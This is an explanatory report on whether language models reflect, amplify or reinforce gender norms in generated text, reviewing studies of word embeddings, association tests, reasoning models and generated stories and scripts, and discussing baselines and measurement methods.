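# Whether Language Models Reflect or Reinforce Gender Norms in the Text They Generate

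## Language models, gender norms and the question about their text

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots run on such models, and people use them for letters, summaries, advice and stories. If someone asks a chatbot for a short story about a nurse and gives no other details, the story will probably use "he" or "she", because it is hard to write even a paragraph of English about one person without a pronoun. It will probably also give the nurse a name and some traits, such as patience. The same is true of a story about an engineer. If the nurse is nearly always a woman and the engineer nearly always a man, the pattern might reflect who does each job, exaggerate the difference, or help slightly to preserve it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

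### How a model produces text, and where gender enters

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well from the words before it. Post-training continues with a smaller stock of examples, ratings and rewards, which make the answers that developers prefer more probable and other answers less so. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, but nothing here turns on that.)

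When a user types a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one word at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In an invented example, a story has reached "The nurse put down the chart and rubbed", and the only possible next words are "her", with a probability of 0.8, and "his", with a probability of 0.2. About 80 in 100 such stories will then have a female nurse. Developers can also set a *temperature*, T, for the sampling. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the two probabilities become 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, and "her" appears about 94 times in 100. Sampling can therefore make a gender difference larger in the generated text than in the learned probabilities,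 without any further training.

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, a sentence about a character called Douloti that contained no pronoun. One sampled continuation used "he" and another used "she". The model predicts the rest of the story from text that includes this pronoun, so a random choice early in a story can influence the rest of the plot.

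The probabilities come mostly from pretraining. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, an account of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, Hafner gives feminist blogs, corporate diversity statements, men's-rights threads on Reddit and celebrity gossip as examples of the training text. Pretraining is designed to pick up patterns in text, so a model can learn from this mixture that a sentence beginning "women are" is likely to continue with a sexist stereotype. Post-training can make such continuations rare, but Hafner, whose team tested 16 models including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, holds that it leaves the learned associations in place. Tests on those models cannot show how deeply post-training changes the much larger systems of 2026.

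A user can also introduce gender in the prompt, by stating it or by mentioning a trait that people associate with one gender. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examines roughly 150,000 children's stories from five models and finds less gender bias when the prompt included stereotyped traits, whichever gender they were associated with, than when it included none, even though a prompt without traits seems more neutral.

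### Sex, gender, stereotypes and norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* provisionally distinguishes sex, which depends on biological features such as chromosomes and sex organs, from gender, which depends on social factors such as role, position, behaviour or identity. Feminists took up the distinction to oppose biological determinism, the view that biology fixes people's character and their place in society. In 1889, for example, Geddes and Thompson attributed women's supposed lack of interest in politics to their metabolism. Most speakers use the two words interchangeably, and philosophers have reached no consensus on which social practices produce gender, or how. One answer, Judith Butler's theory of gender performativity, is that repeated acts and speech produce it.

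In a story, "The patient was eight weeks pregnant" conveys something about the patient's sex, while "Mrs Dunn hung up her coat" conveys gender through a title and a pronoun, without describing her body. Since characters have no bodies to examine, Lucy and Bamman use what they call conceptual gender, the gender a perceiver infers from cues like these.

A gender stereotype is a belief that links a trait, role or activity to one gender. The sentence "Like most women, she was good with the frightened ones" expresses one. *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, a review of research on the workplace, notes that such beliefs, accurate or not, affect how people judge others. It describes two recurring clusters, which link men with agency (assertive, independent, able) and women with communality (caring, helpful, sensitive).

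In *Gender norms and social norms*, Cislaghi and Heise (2019) define gender norms as the social norms that determine which actions count as "acceptable and appropriate" for women and for men in a particular society or group. They add that social interaction produces and reproduces these norms. They also distinguish norms from personal attitudes. For example, a girl may want to carry condoms but not do so because she expects people to gossip.

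Such expectations can be descriptive, about what people do, or prescriptive, about what they ought to do. *The G-NORM Scale*, a paper on measuring gender norms, gives an example of each. The belief that most girls in a community marry before 18 is descriptive, and the belief that most people there think girls *should* marry before 18 is prescriptive, or "injunctive" in the paper's terms. In a story, "All the other engineers on the site were men" conveys a descriptive norm, and "A lady does not shout across a building site" conveys a prescriptive one.

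The difference between descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes matters most when someone breaks them. Drawing on earlier research, Koenig (2018) explains in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* that breaking descriptive expectations tends to cause surprise, while breaking prescriptive ones brings anger and penalties, such as being disliked or passed over for a job. In Koenig's own three studies, all with American and mostly white samples, participants rated how desirable society finds 21 characteristics in males and females of various ages. The ratings indicated that women should be communal and avoid dominance, and that men should be agentic and avoid being weak, emotional or shy. The prescriptions were stricter overall for boys and men, so a study that looks only at women in generated text would leave out the stricter set.

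A text can mention a norm without supporting it. "Her father believed that bridges were no work for a woman" attributes the norm to a character. Without the first four words, the sentence becomes the narrator's endorsement of the norm. A longer version defies it: "Her father believed that bridges were no work for a woman, and drove home every night across one of hers." All three versions contain the same seven words about bridges, so a program that counts phrases will score them alike.

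A story can also follow a gender norm without stating it. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) used a program to infer unstated things about the protagonists of stories written by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A classifier given only those inferences guessed the protagonist's gender correctly in 68 percent of the test stories. The stories evidently implied different things about women and men. A classifier of this kind cannot detect whether the stories presented those differences approvingly.

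### Four claims inside "the model is biased"

Calling a model biased can mean at least four things. Its text may *reflect* a gender norm, meaning it matches a stated baseline: labour statistics, people's beliefs, published fiction, or what people write in answer to the same prompt. It may *amplify* the norm by showing a larger difference between genders than the baseline does. It may *shift* away from the baseline in another way, for example by raising the share of women in every occupation. Or it may *reinforce* the norm by making people's beliefs, writing or behaviour conform to it more than they would have without the text.

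A hypothetical town illustrates the difference between reflecting and reinforcing gender norms. Women are 80 percent of its nurses and 20 percent of its engineers, and a model writes a hundred stories about each job.

| | Women among the nurses | Women among the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The town (baseline) | 80% | 20% |
| Stories that reflect it | 80% | 20% |
| Stories that amplify it | 95% | 5% |
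| Stories that shift | 90% | 40% |

Anyone who has the stories and the town's employment figures can tell which row applies without studying any readers, but no row can show reinforcement. To test for that, a researcher would have to randomly assign some of the town's children to read the stories and others not to, then ask both groups who can become an engineer. The results might not follow the table. Stories that match the employment figures might still strengthen the children's expectations, and the children might not take wildly exaggerated stories seriously. The stories in the bottom row could weaken an expectation about engineers while strengthening one about nurses.

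Some studies find that language models reflect the gender patterns in human writing, while others find that they depart from them. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compares human stories with stories by GPT-3.5 on the same prompts. In both sets, female protagonists have less dominance and stronger associations with appearance than male ones, so the model reflected its human baseline in this respect. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compares stories by people and two OpenAI models about humans who create artificial humans. A quarter of GPT-4's stories contained a same-sex relationship, and its stories were significantly more diverse in gender and sexuality than the human ones. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a similar departure in a study by Spillner, where ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in female-dominated jobs and in some male-dominated ones, perhaps because of efforts to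 avoid bias.

Writers on the subject easily move between saying that models reflect gender norms and saying that they reinforce them. *Experimental Narratives* concludes that the GPT models to an extent "keep reinforcing" gender bias, but its evidence is how the stories describe their protagonists. *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, a Science in School article for teachers, says that AI can reinforce stereotypes because models learn from biased data, perpetuate its stereotypes and might amplify them. That conclusion is about the effect on people, and it may well be true, but biased data alone does not establish it.

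### Early studies, 2016 to 2021

Much of the early work concerned word embeddings, which don't generate text. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, and places words used in similar contexts close together. Differences between vectors capture relations between words, so man − woman is close to king − queen. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in an embedding trained on Google News, man − woman was also close to computer programmer − homemaker. They searched for word pairs whose difference was nearly parallel to she − he, and showed 150 of the resulting analogies to American crowd workers, with ten workers judging each one. For 29 of these, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, at least half of the ten saw a gender stereotype.

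Counting how often words appear together would have been simpler but misleading. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse" because writers leave out what they think is obvious. The embedding still placed "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", because it is based on all the contexts in which a word occurs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that embeddings could amplify bias as well as reflect it. They give the hypothetical example of a search engine that ranks a computer science student's page lower because the name on it is Mary and not John, which makes women in the field harder to find and widens the gap. In this report's terms, the example mainly describes reinforcement. Soon afterwards, Zhao and colleagues measured amplification in image recognition. Their work, cited in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), found that trained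 models showed more gender bias than their training data.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) compared associations in a word embedding trained on web text with human results on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people pair one idea with another. The embedding reproduced a range of human biases. Some were harmless, such as those about flowers and insects, and others were troubling. The researchers called a third group "simply veridical" because they matched the actual distribution of women and men across careers. "Reflect" could therefore mean matching either the associations people make or the jobs they hold. When the paper appeared in *Science*, Narayanan said in a University of Bath release (2017) that such systems "may be perpetuating" patterns that society is trying to leave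 behind. The "may" was appropriate because the study tested word vectors and did not measure their effect on people's behaviour.

With GPT-2, researchers could study sentences that a model had written. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave models openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for". One version of GPT-2 wrote that the man worked as "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and the woman as a prostitute. Ordinary sentiment scores missed much of this, since a sentence about working as a pimp contains no unpleasant adjectives. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to measure *regard*, meaning how well or badly a text makes a group look, and applied it to 500 continuations for each group and type of opening. GPT-2 was more negative about women after openings about work and more negative about men after openings about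 reputation. The study compared groups only within the model's output, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 reproduced the bias in its training text or amplified it.

Lucy and Bamman took sentences about 2,154 characters from 402 books of contemporary English fiction, had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times, and compared the results with the books' own continuations. GPT-3's stories associated feminine characters more with family, emotions and body parts, and masculine characters more with politics, war, sports and crime. These differences correlated strongly with those in the books (0.84). They persisted in pairs of stories where GPT-3 had continued the same prompt with a feminine character in one and a masculine character in the other. Even when prompts contained powerful verbs, characters who were not masculine were still portrayed as less powerful, on average, than masculine characters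 in general. These results are good evidence that GPT-3 reflected the gender patterns in this body of fiction. Lucy and Bamman also remark that stories can reinforce real stereotypes, but they did not test the effect of GPT-3's stories on readers.

### Generated text in everyday use

GPT-3's stories mostly interested researchers and enthusiasts, but a parent can now ask a chatbot for a bedtime story with their child's name in it. The same systems draft references, job advertisements and replies to worried questions. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how the recipient's gender changes the roles, domains and traits in generated children's stories. By its standard, changing the child from a girl to a boy should not systematically restrict what the characters can do or be when nobody has specified the child's interests. A model could therefore fail even if its stories matched the gender patterns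 in published children's books.

People worried about gender norms in children's books long before language models existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these books cast males as adventurers and leaders and females as helpers and followers. Some publishers turned to animals without a gender, but parents reading aloud made most of them masculine. Language models add quantity and a certain sameness. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* found that GPT-3.5's stories varied less than human ones in how positive, active and in control their characters were. Forty stories from one chatbot may therefore reflect far fewer writing habits than forty books by different authors.

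## Ways of measuring gender in generated text

To test whether a chatbot writes most nurses as women, a researcher can examine the probabilities the model assigns to words, ask it to choose between two answers, or collect several hundred of its stories and count the nurses who are women. These methods measure different things, and a model can look unbiased by one and strongly biased by another.

### Word probabilities, forced choices and direct questions

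The method that takes the least computation doesn't generate any text. The researcher enters the start of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and records the model's probability for each possible next word. Lum, Anthis and colleagues ran this test on 40 occupations in *Bias in Language Models* (2025). They added up the probabilities of eleven male words, such as "he", "his" and "boy", did the same for eleven female words, and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. The result has no sampling error, but the rescaling can make a rare event look important. If the female words have a total probability of 0.009 after "nurse is" and the male words 0.001, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.1, although 99 continuations in 100 would begin with some other word, perhaps "responsible". The method also requires access to the probabilities, which Lum and colleagues did not have for GPT-4.

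In a forced-choice test, the model picks from a list. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave models a sentence about a person with some physical attribute, such as a moustache, and asked for the most likely next word from a list such as "He", "The", "That", "Rabbit" and "She". They shuffled the options, repeated the question and counted the answers. This count doesn't show how close each choice was. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.55 and "she" 0.45, and always outputs the more likely word, will choose "he" every time. Gao and Kreiss found that counting choices often exaggerated small shifts in the underlying probabilities.

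In a pronoun resolution test, a model must choose which person a pronoun refers to, and only one choice is correct. WinoBias, a widely used set of test sentences, includes "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." In an earlier version of their paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked models who "he" referred to, then changed "he" to "she" and asked again. The correct answer is the physician both times. If a model gave "physician" a probability of 0.9 with "he" and 0.6 with "she", the difference of 0.3 would measure its reliance on the stereotype. This tests reading rather than writing, so a model that resolves both pronouns perfectly might still make every physician in its own stories a man.

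Asking a model directly about gender can separate descriptive norms from prescriptive ones more easily than counting pronouns can, since "Who usually works as a nurse?" and "Who ought to work as a nurse?" are different questions. An accurate answer to the first is not evidence of bias. Developers prepare models for questions like the second in post-training, so a careful answer may reveal little about how the model portrays gender in stories. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 questions about social groups that it could not answer from the information supplied, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

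### Association tests

Bai and colleagues suspected that these good results came from asking about bias too openly. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people report when asked about their attitudes, from implicit bias, which appears in indirect tasks. In the Implicit Association Test, researchers infer implicit bias from how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A chatbot has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues used its choice of words instead. They gave the model a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and told it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each.

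The score is the share of Julia's words that are family words, plus the share of Ben's words that are career words, minus one. A perfectly stereotypical list scores 1, an even one 0, and a perfectly reversed one −1. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 assigned school subjects to "girl" or "boy". It gave "boy" physics, astronomy, engineering, maths and geology, along with philosophy and history, and gave "girl" the other seven, including biology and chemistry. Five of the seven subjects on each side fit the stereotype, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

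The full study gave about 33,600 prompts to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, all with post-training meant to align them with human values. The explicit tests covered only GPT-4. On average, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The two exceptions concerned Asian and Hispanic names. Associations were strongest for race, followed by gender. Models tended to link women with home, the humanities and words for powerlessness, and all eight linked boys with science. Larger models tended to have higher scores.

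The format inflates these numbers somewhat because the model has to put a name after every word, even when it has only a slight preference, and cannot answer "neither." A score of zero means an even split, so the test cannot show whether GPT-4's associations are stronger or weaker than people's. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with human ones and against drawing conclusions about conscious or unconscious states.

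The researchers also tested whether the associations carry over into decisions. In one prompt, GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the weddings workshop. Decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the associations. The bias shrank when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. When asked whether a female student should study science, it said yes 91 percent of the time, and when asked whether she should study the humanities, it always said yes.

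In a further analysis of GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This figure is less impressive than it looks because Bai and colleagues put both tasks in a single prompt, so GPT-4 made each decision after listing its associations and might have just stayed consistent with that list. They also designed the decisions to match the word lists, and acknowledge that this may limit how far the result applies to ordinary use.

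### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, count the tokens in those steps and treat the count as a counterpart to human reaction time. Their prompt lists words for men, women, career and family, then gives a rule for grouping them. The compatible rule puts men with career and women with family, and the incompatible rule does the reverse. The model must then classify a single name. In their illustration, "Steve" takes 64 reasoning tokens under the compatible rule and 192 under the incompatible one. The model can follow both rules correctly, so the token counts can differ even when the answers show no difference.

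Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models. Three tests paired men and women with career or family, mathematics or arts, and science or arts. On all three, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B used more tokens under the incompatible rule. Across the tests, o3-mini used about 53 percent more on average, while DeepSeek-R1's differences were smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens under the stereotypical rule, roughly 67 more for career and for mathematics and 48 more for science. Three of the models showed no significant difference when the rule paired mental and physical illnesses with "temporary" and "permanent", and DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b showed none on one of the three race tests.

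Claude often identified the task as an Implicit Association Test in its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. Lee and Lai think safety training probably explains the reversal. That explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because Claude mentioned the test more often under the incompatible rule but wrote more under the compatible one.

All five models also used more tokens when the rule paired insects with pleasant words, so the measure seems to pick up conflict with any familiar association, social or otherwise. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. A reasoning model forms a quick first guess and tends to write more when its later reasoning contradicts that guess. It would be risky to read the steps as a record of effort or hesitation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research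 in which models performed almost as well with half of their reasoning cut out. Token counts are decent evidence that a model has learned an association, but they are a weak guide to what it will write in a story.

Reasoning can also change a model's answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word test to models from four developers, with and without reasoning, and averaged the scores over fifteen stereotypes.

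| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The small change for Gemini was not statistically significant. The large reduction for Claude is better evidence than the one for OpenAI, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in one Claude model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may differ in other ways. Among the fifteen stereotypes, the link between gendered names and career or family showed the second-largest reduction.

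Apsel and Jones tested whether the reduction occurs because reasoning weakens word associations in general. They used words such as "cause", a neutral word that tends to appear near bad things, and "restore", which tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning did not significantly change those associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning brings in values from post-training, which would include objections to stereotypes but nothing about the word "cause". This remains a guess, because companies keep most of their training methods secret. However, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction from reasoning in a study of ten models.

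Results for OpenAI's reasoning models depend on the test. o3-mini wrote more when it had to break a stereotype, while o3 gave far less stereotyped answers than GPT-4.1. Researchers describe both tests as measuring implicit bias or something similar, but only o3's answers are text that a user would normally use.

### Open-ended text, and whether short tests predict it

Open-ended generation comes closest to ordinary use. Lum and colleagues asked models for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, a short profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. They collected 30 texts for each task and occupation from most models, and 64 from the Flan-PaLM models.

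Researchers then have to decide what gender each text contains. Lum and colleagues classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male and as female otherwise, and they dropped texts with no gendered pronouns. This rule counts a tie as female, may drop a story whose heroine is always "they", and could count a story about a girl who becomes an engineer as male if her father does most of the talking. Coding by names avoids the last problem if the program can find the main character's name, but it needs a list of male and female names, and some names, such as Alex, are both. Word lists can pick up traits and roles that pronouns miss but, as with the sentence about bridges, they cannot separate a narrator's view from a character's.

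From the male and female shares for each occupation, Lum and colleagues calculated three scores. With *p*ₘ and *p*𝒻 for the male and female shares, *neutrality* is the average of |*p*ₘ − *p*𝒻|, the size of the gap regardless of direction. *Skew* is the average of *p*ₘ − *p*𝒻, which is positive when men predominate overall. *Stereotype* is the average share of the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation, minus the average share of the other. Here are the scores for the stories about the hypothetical town, with one extra row:

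| Women among the nurses and engineers in the stories | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (reflects the town) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 95% and 5% (amplifies) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 90% and 40% (shifts) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 80% and 80% (also shifts) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same neutrality score, even though the last model changed the engineers from mostly men to mostly women. Stories that match the town exactly still score 0.6 for stereotype, because zero means parity. These scores can be used to compare models with each other, but they cannot show whether a model reflects a society or exaggerates it.

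Lum and colleagues then asked whether the "nurse is" test predicts the results for longer texts. They ranked seven models by each score on the short test and on each of the three realistic tasks, then compared the rankings. The nine resulting rank correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The least biased of the three Llama-2 models was the same on the short test and the realistic tasks in three of nine comparisons, as often as expected by chance. The realistic tasks hardly predicted one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that shows little gender bias in bedtime stories may still show it in language exercises.

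With only seven models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. It leaves anyone who relies on short tests without evidence that they work, but it doesn't prove that the tests are useless. Lum and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

Some studies test whether a model's internal representations predict its output. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between GPT-4's word associations and bias in embeddings, though they had to take the embeddings from other OpenAI models. *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compares embeddings and outputs from the same models for seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation was 0.55 in the chat version of LLaMA-2-7b, which had received post-training. In BERT, an older model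 that fills in missing words, it was 0.39 and fell just short of significance. The version of LLaMA-2 without post-training gave intermediate and inconsistent results.

In this case, the chat version's output followed its embeddings more closely, whereas one would expect the opposite if post-training merely hid the model's associations. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation, so examining the embeddings is still a poor substitute for reading the stories.

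### Sensitivity to wording

Gao and Kreiss tested how much the wording of a prompt affects a model's choice of pronoun. They started from plain sentences, such as "There is a person with long hair", and looked at which pronoun the model would use next. Then they added an instruction to complete the description, or to do so "while inferring the described person's gender". They scored each change in wording by adding the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halving the total. If the shares go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45, the changes are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.35, and the score is 0.4. Across several kinds of task, most of the six models averaged about 0.5, meaning that about half of the pronoun probability shifted from one pronoun to another. Llama-3.1-8B was much less sensitive to wording.

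They also repeated tests from two earlier studies. In one, they added "Gender Bias Test:" before the original prompts. The bias score of Flan-T5-large, a Google model, went from 0.42 to −0.10 on one set of questions, reversing the direction of the bias. For Flan-T5-xxl, it dropped from 0.80 to 0.19.

A model's gender pattern always depends on the prompts, and three words can reverse a bias score. GPT-4 therefore has no single bias score, and a claim based on one wording, or a ranking of models based on one short test, deserves little trust. A sceptic might conclude that the scores reflect only the researcher's choice of prompt and that there was never anything to measure, but this is only partly right.

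The larger conclusion doesn't follow, because the changes that Gao and Kreiss found are far from random. Across their models, prompts that mentioned gender or resembled a test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, whereas noise would have pushed different models in different directions. Gao and Kreiss suspect that models have learned from their training how people write in such contexts, and they see no need to suppose that a model is aware of being tested. Some of the change is also reasonable, because asking for a "gendered pronoun" is different from asking for the first word that comes to mind and ought to get a different answer.

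A gender difference can vary in size from prompt to prompt and still keep the same direction. Suppose twenty wordings of a request for a story about a nurse produce between 70 and 95 percent women. No single figure would be exact, but the model would clearly favour female nurses. The real results have some of this stability. Apsel and Jones found stereotyped associations in newer models from all four developers when reasoning was off, as Bai and colleagues had in older ones. Both studies used the same forced format, so they could share a flaw, but Lucy and Bamman found gender differences in GPT-3's stories with an entirely different method.

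### What a sound study must report

A study should first report its exact prompts, including any system instructions, because its results depend so much on them. It should use several wordings and report the range of results as well as the average. It should also name the language. Gao and Kreiss tested only English, where writers can avoid gender by using "they". Turkish has one third-person pronoun for everyone, so counting pronouns would reveal nothing about gender. In Spanish, a writer usually has to choose between *enfermera* (female nurse) and *enfermero* (male nurse), so the noun shows gender even without a pronoun.

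Readers need to know a model's version, the date, the temperature and whether reasoning was on, because the name "ChatGPT" alone doesn't sufficiently describe a model. The reasoning setting alone cut Claude Opus 4.1's score by more than two-thirds.

Counts from small samples are imprecise. If 24 of 30 nurse stories have a female nurse, the share is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With so few stories, a researcher could not reliably distinguish a model that reflects the hypothetical town from one that raises the share of female nurses to 90 percent. With a thousand stories, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. But generating more stories from the same prompt does not reduce the uncertainty over the prompt's wording.

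The coding rule needs the same precision, down to ties, missing pronouns and refusals. Even a simple score can have two versions. Bai and colleagues' formula divides by the number of words that each name received, while Apsel and Jones divide by the number of words in each category. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and one of seven office words, and Ben gets the rest, the formula gives 0.35 and the other method gives 0.29. (The worked example in Bai and colleagues' own paper uses the second method.)

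Finally, a study has to state its baseline. Stories in which 80 percent of nurses are women would reflect the hypothetical town, but they would exaggerate the gender difference in a town where women are 60 percent of nurses and understate it in one where they are 95 percent.

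## Reflection: what the text is compared with

The statement that language models reflect society is neither true nor false until someone names a baseline. Suppose women hold 30 percent of the jobs in some occupation, the public thinks they hold 15 percent, and 10 percent of the film characters with that job are women. If 15 percent of a model's characters in that job are women, its stories reflect public belief, understate women's share of the jobs and overstate their share of the film roles.

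### Four baselines

Researchers can compare a model's text with labour statistics on who does a job, surveys of who people think does it, or counts of the characters who appear in published media. They can also give people the same prompt as the model and compare their responses with the model's.

Each of these comparisons covers only part of society. Labour statistics mostly cover paid work, so they are little help on who plays with the children. Survey results about beliefs depend on who answers, and a count of characters in hospital dramas may differ from a count in war films. Giving people and models the same prompt is the fairest way to compare their writing, although the result still depends on which people write, and when.

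The same text can fit some baselines and not others, as the ages of women and men show. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half under female names and half under male ones. Within the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the résumés do not reflect the workforce. The age gap does run in the same direction as in online media, where female celebrities in a large set of images from the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger than male ones. The résumés also resemble the beliefs of American participants, who guessed that the workers in an occupation were about two years younger when they thought most of them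 were women.

*Experimental Narratives* compared stories about artificial humans that people and GPT models wrote from identical prompts. In one prompt, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it, and the writer continues the story. The creator was a woman in 10 percent of 250 stories by American crowd workers and in 25 percent of 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with GPT-4 accounting for nearly all of the difference. The creator is traditionally a man in published fiction on this theme, which goes back to Ovid's Pygmalion, so the models departed from both the crowd workers' stories and the literary tradition. But the artificial human was male in 22.5 percent of the models' stories and 26.8 percent of the human ones, which is close enough to count as reflection in a sample this small. The crowd workers wrote in 2019 and the models in 2023, so the percentages are now of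 historical interest, but they still show that a set of stories can match a baseline for one character and miss it for another.

### Direct answers and scripts in four countries

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models with three of the four baselines. The study began with a survey of 695 adults recruited through Facebook advertisements (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States). The survey covered 22 roles: 12 occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and 10 domestic activities, such as shopping for groceries. Respondents said who most often does each role in their country, on a five-step scale from "almost always" men to "almost always" women, so the question concerns descriptive norms.

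Kazemi and colleagues checked the answers against official figures where they could. In the United States, beliefs about the twelve occupations had a correlation of 0.95 with labour statistics. In India the correlation was only 0.42 overall, with 0.89 for five formal occupations, including doctor and engineer, and about zero for informal work such as farming and handicrafts. The researchers point out that official surveys tend to miss women's informal work. The respondents, who were mostly young, urban and educated, may also know little about subsistence farming. Either way, a model could not have reflected both Indian beliefs and Indian statistics about these informal jobs.

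Beliefs also differed between countries. Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men. A model that always associates secretaries with the same gender would contradict beliefs in at least one of the two countries.

Kazemi and colleagues then asked eight models the survey question directly and also requested media scripts from them without mentioning gender, for example a short video "featuring an American person working as a medical doctor". The models were GPT-5.1, four general models with downloadable weights, and three models adapted to Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian languages. The script prompts covered five types of media, with five wordings each, and came in English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Another model, GPT-4o mini, identified each protagonist's gender. It agreed with human readers on 69 of the 71 scripts in which two readers had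 both identified a specific gender.

The researchers compared the scripts with the survey on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female). A script scored −2 for a male protagonist, +2 for a female one, and 0 if it had no single protagonist or no clear gender. A direct answer could also score −1 for "most often men" or +1 for "most often women". A mean score *s* converts to a male share of (2 − *s*)/4, so "most often men" becomes 75 percent. That conversion is an assumption, since someone who says "most often" may well mean 60 percent.

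For the five general models, the direct answers averaged 44 percent male across the 22 roles. Their correlation with the survey averaged 0.81, so they reflected fairly well which roles people in each country associate with men or women. The scripts averaged 66 percent male, and men's share was higher than in the survey for 19 of the 22 roles. The scripts' average falls between the models' direct answers and the 75 percent for film and television, where research reports roughly three male characters for every female one.

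The largest change was for cooks, who were 16 percent male in the direct answers and 79 percent male in the scripts. Some of this may come from the wording. The question in the direct prompt was who "typically does the following", followed by "cook", which could easily mean making dinner at home. The script prompt presented cooking as an occupation, which might suggest a restaurant chef. The Yoruba translation also confused "cook" with "police officer". Other roles had neither problem and still changed a lot. Across all eight models, the person playing with children was male in about 17 percent of direct answers and 63 percent of scripts. For grocery shopping, the male share rose from 11 to 50 percent.

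Kazemi and colleagues interpret the models as converging with film and television. The averages support this, but the figures for individual roles fit less well. By the same conversion, about 42 percent of the doctors in the scripts were women, compared with 16 percent in a study of films from several countries. For legislators the figures are about 34 and 10 percent, and for university teachers 39 and 6 percent. The film study's job categories are slightly different. Doctors, legislators and engineers were also less male in the scripts than in the models' direct answers.

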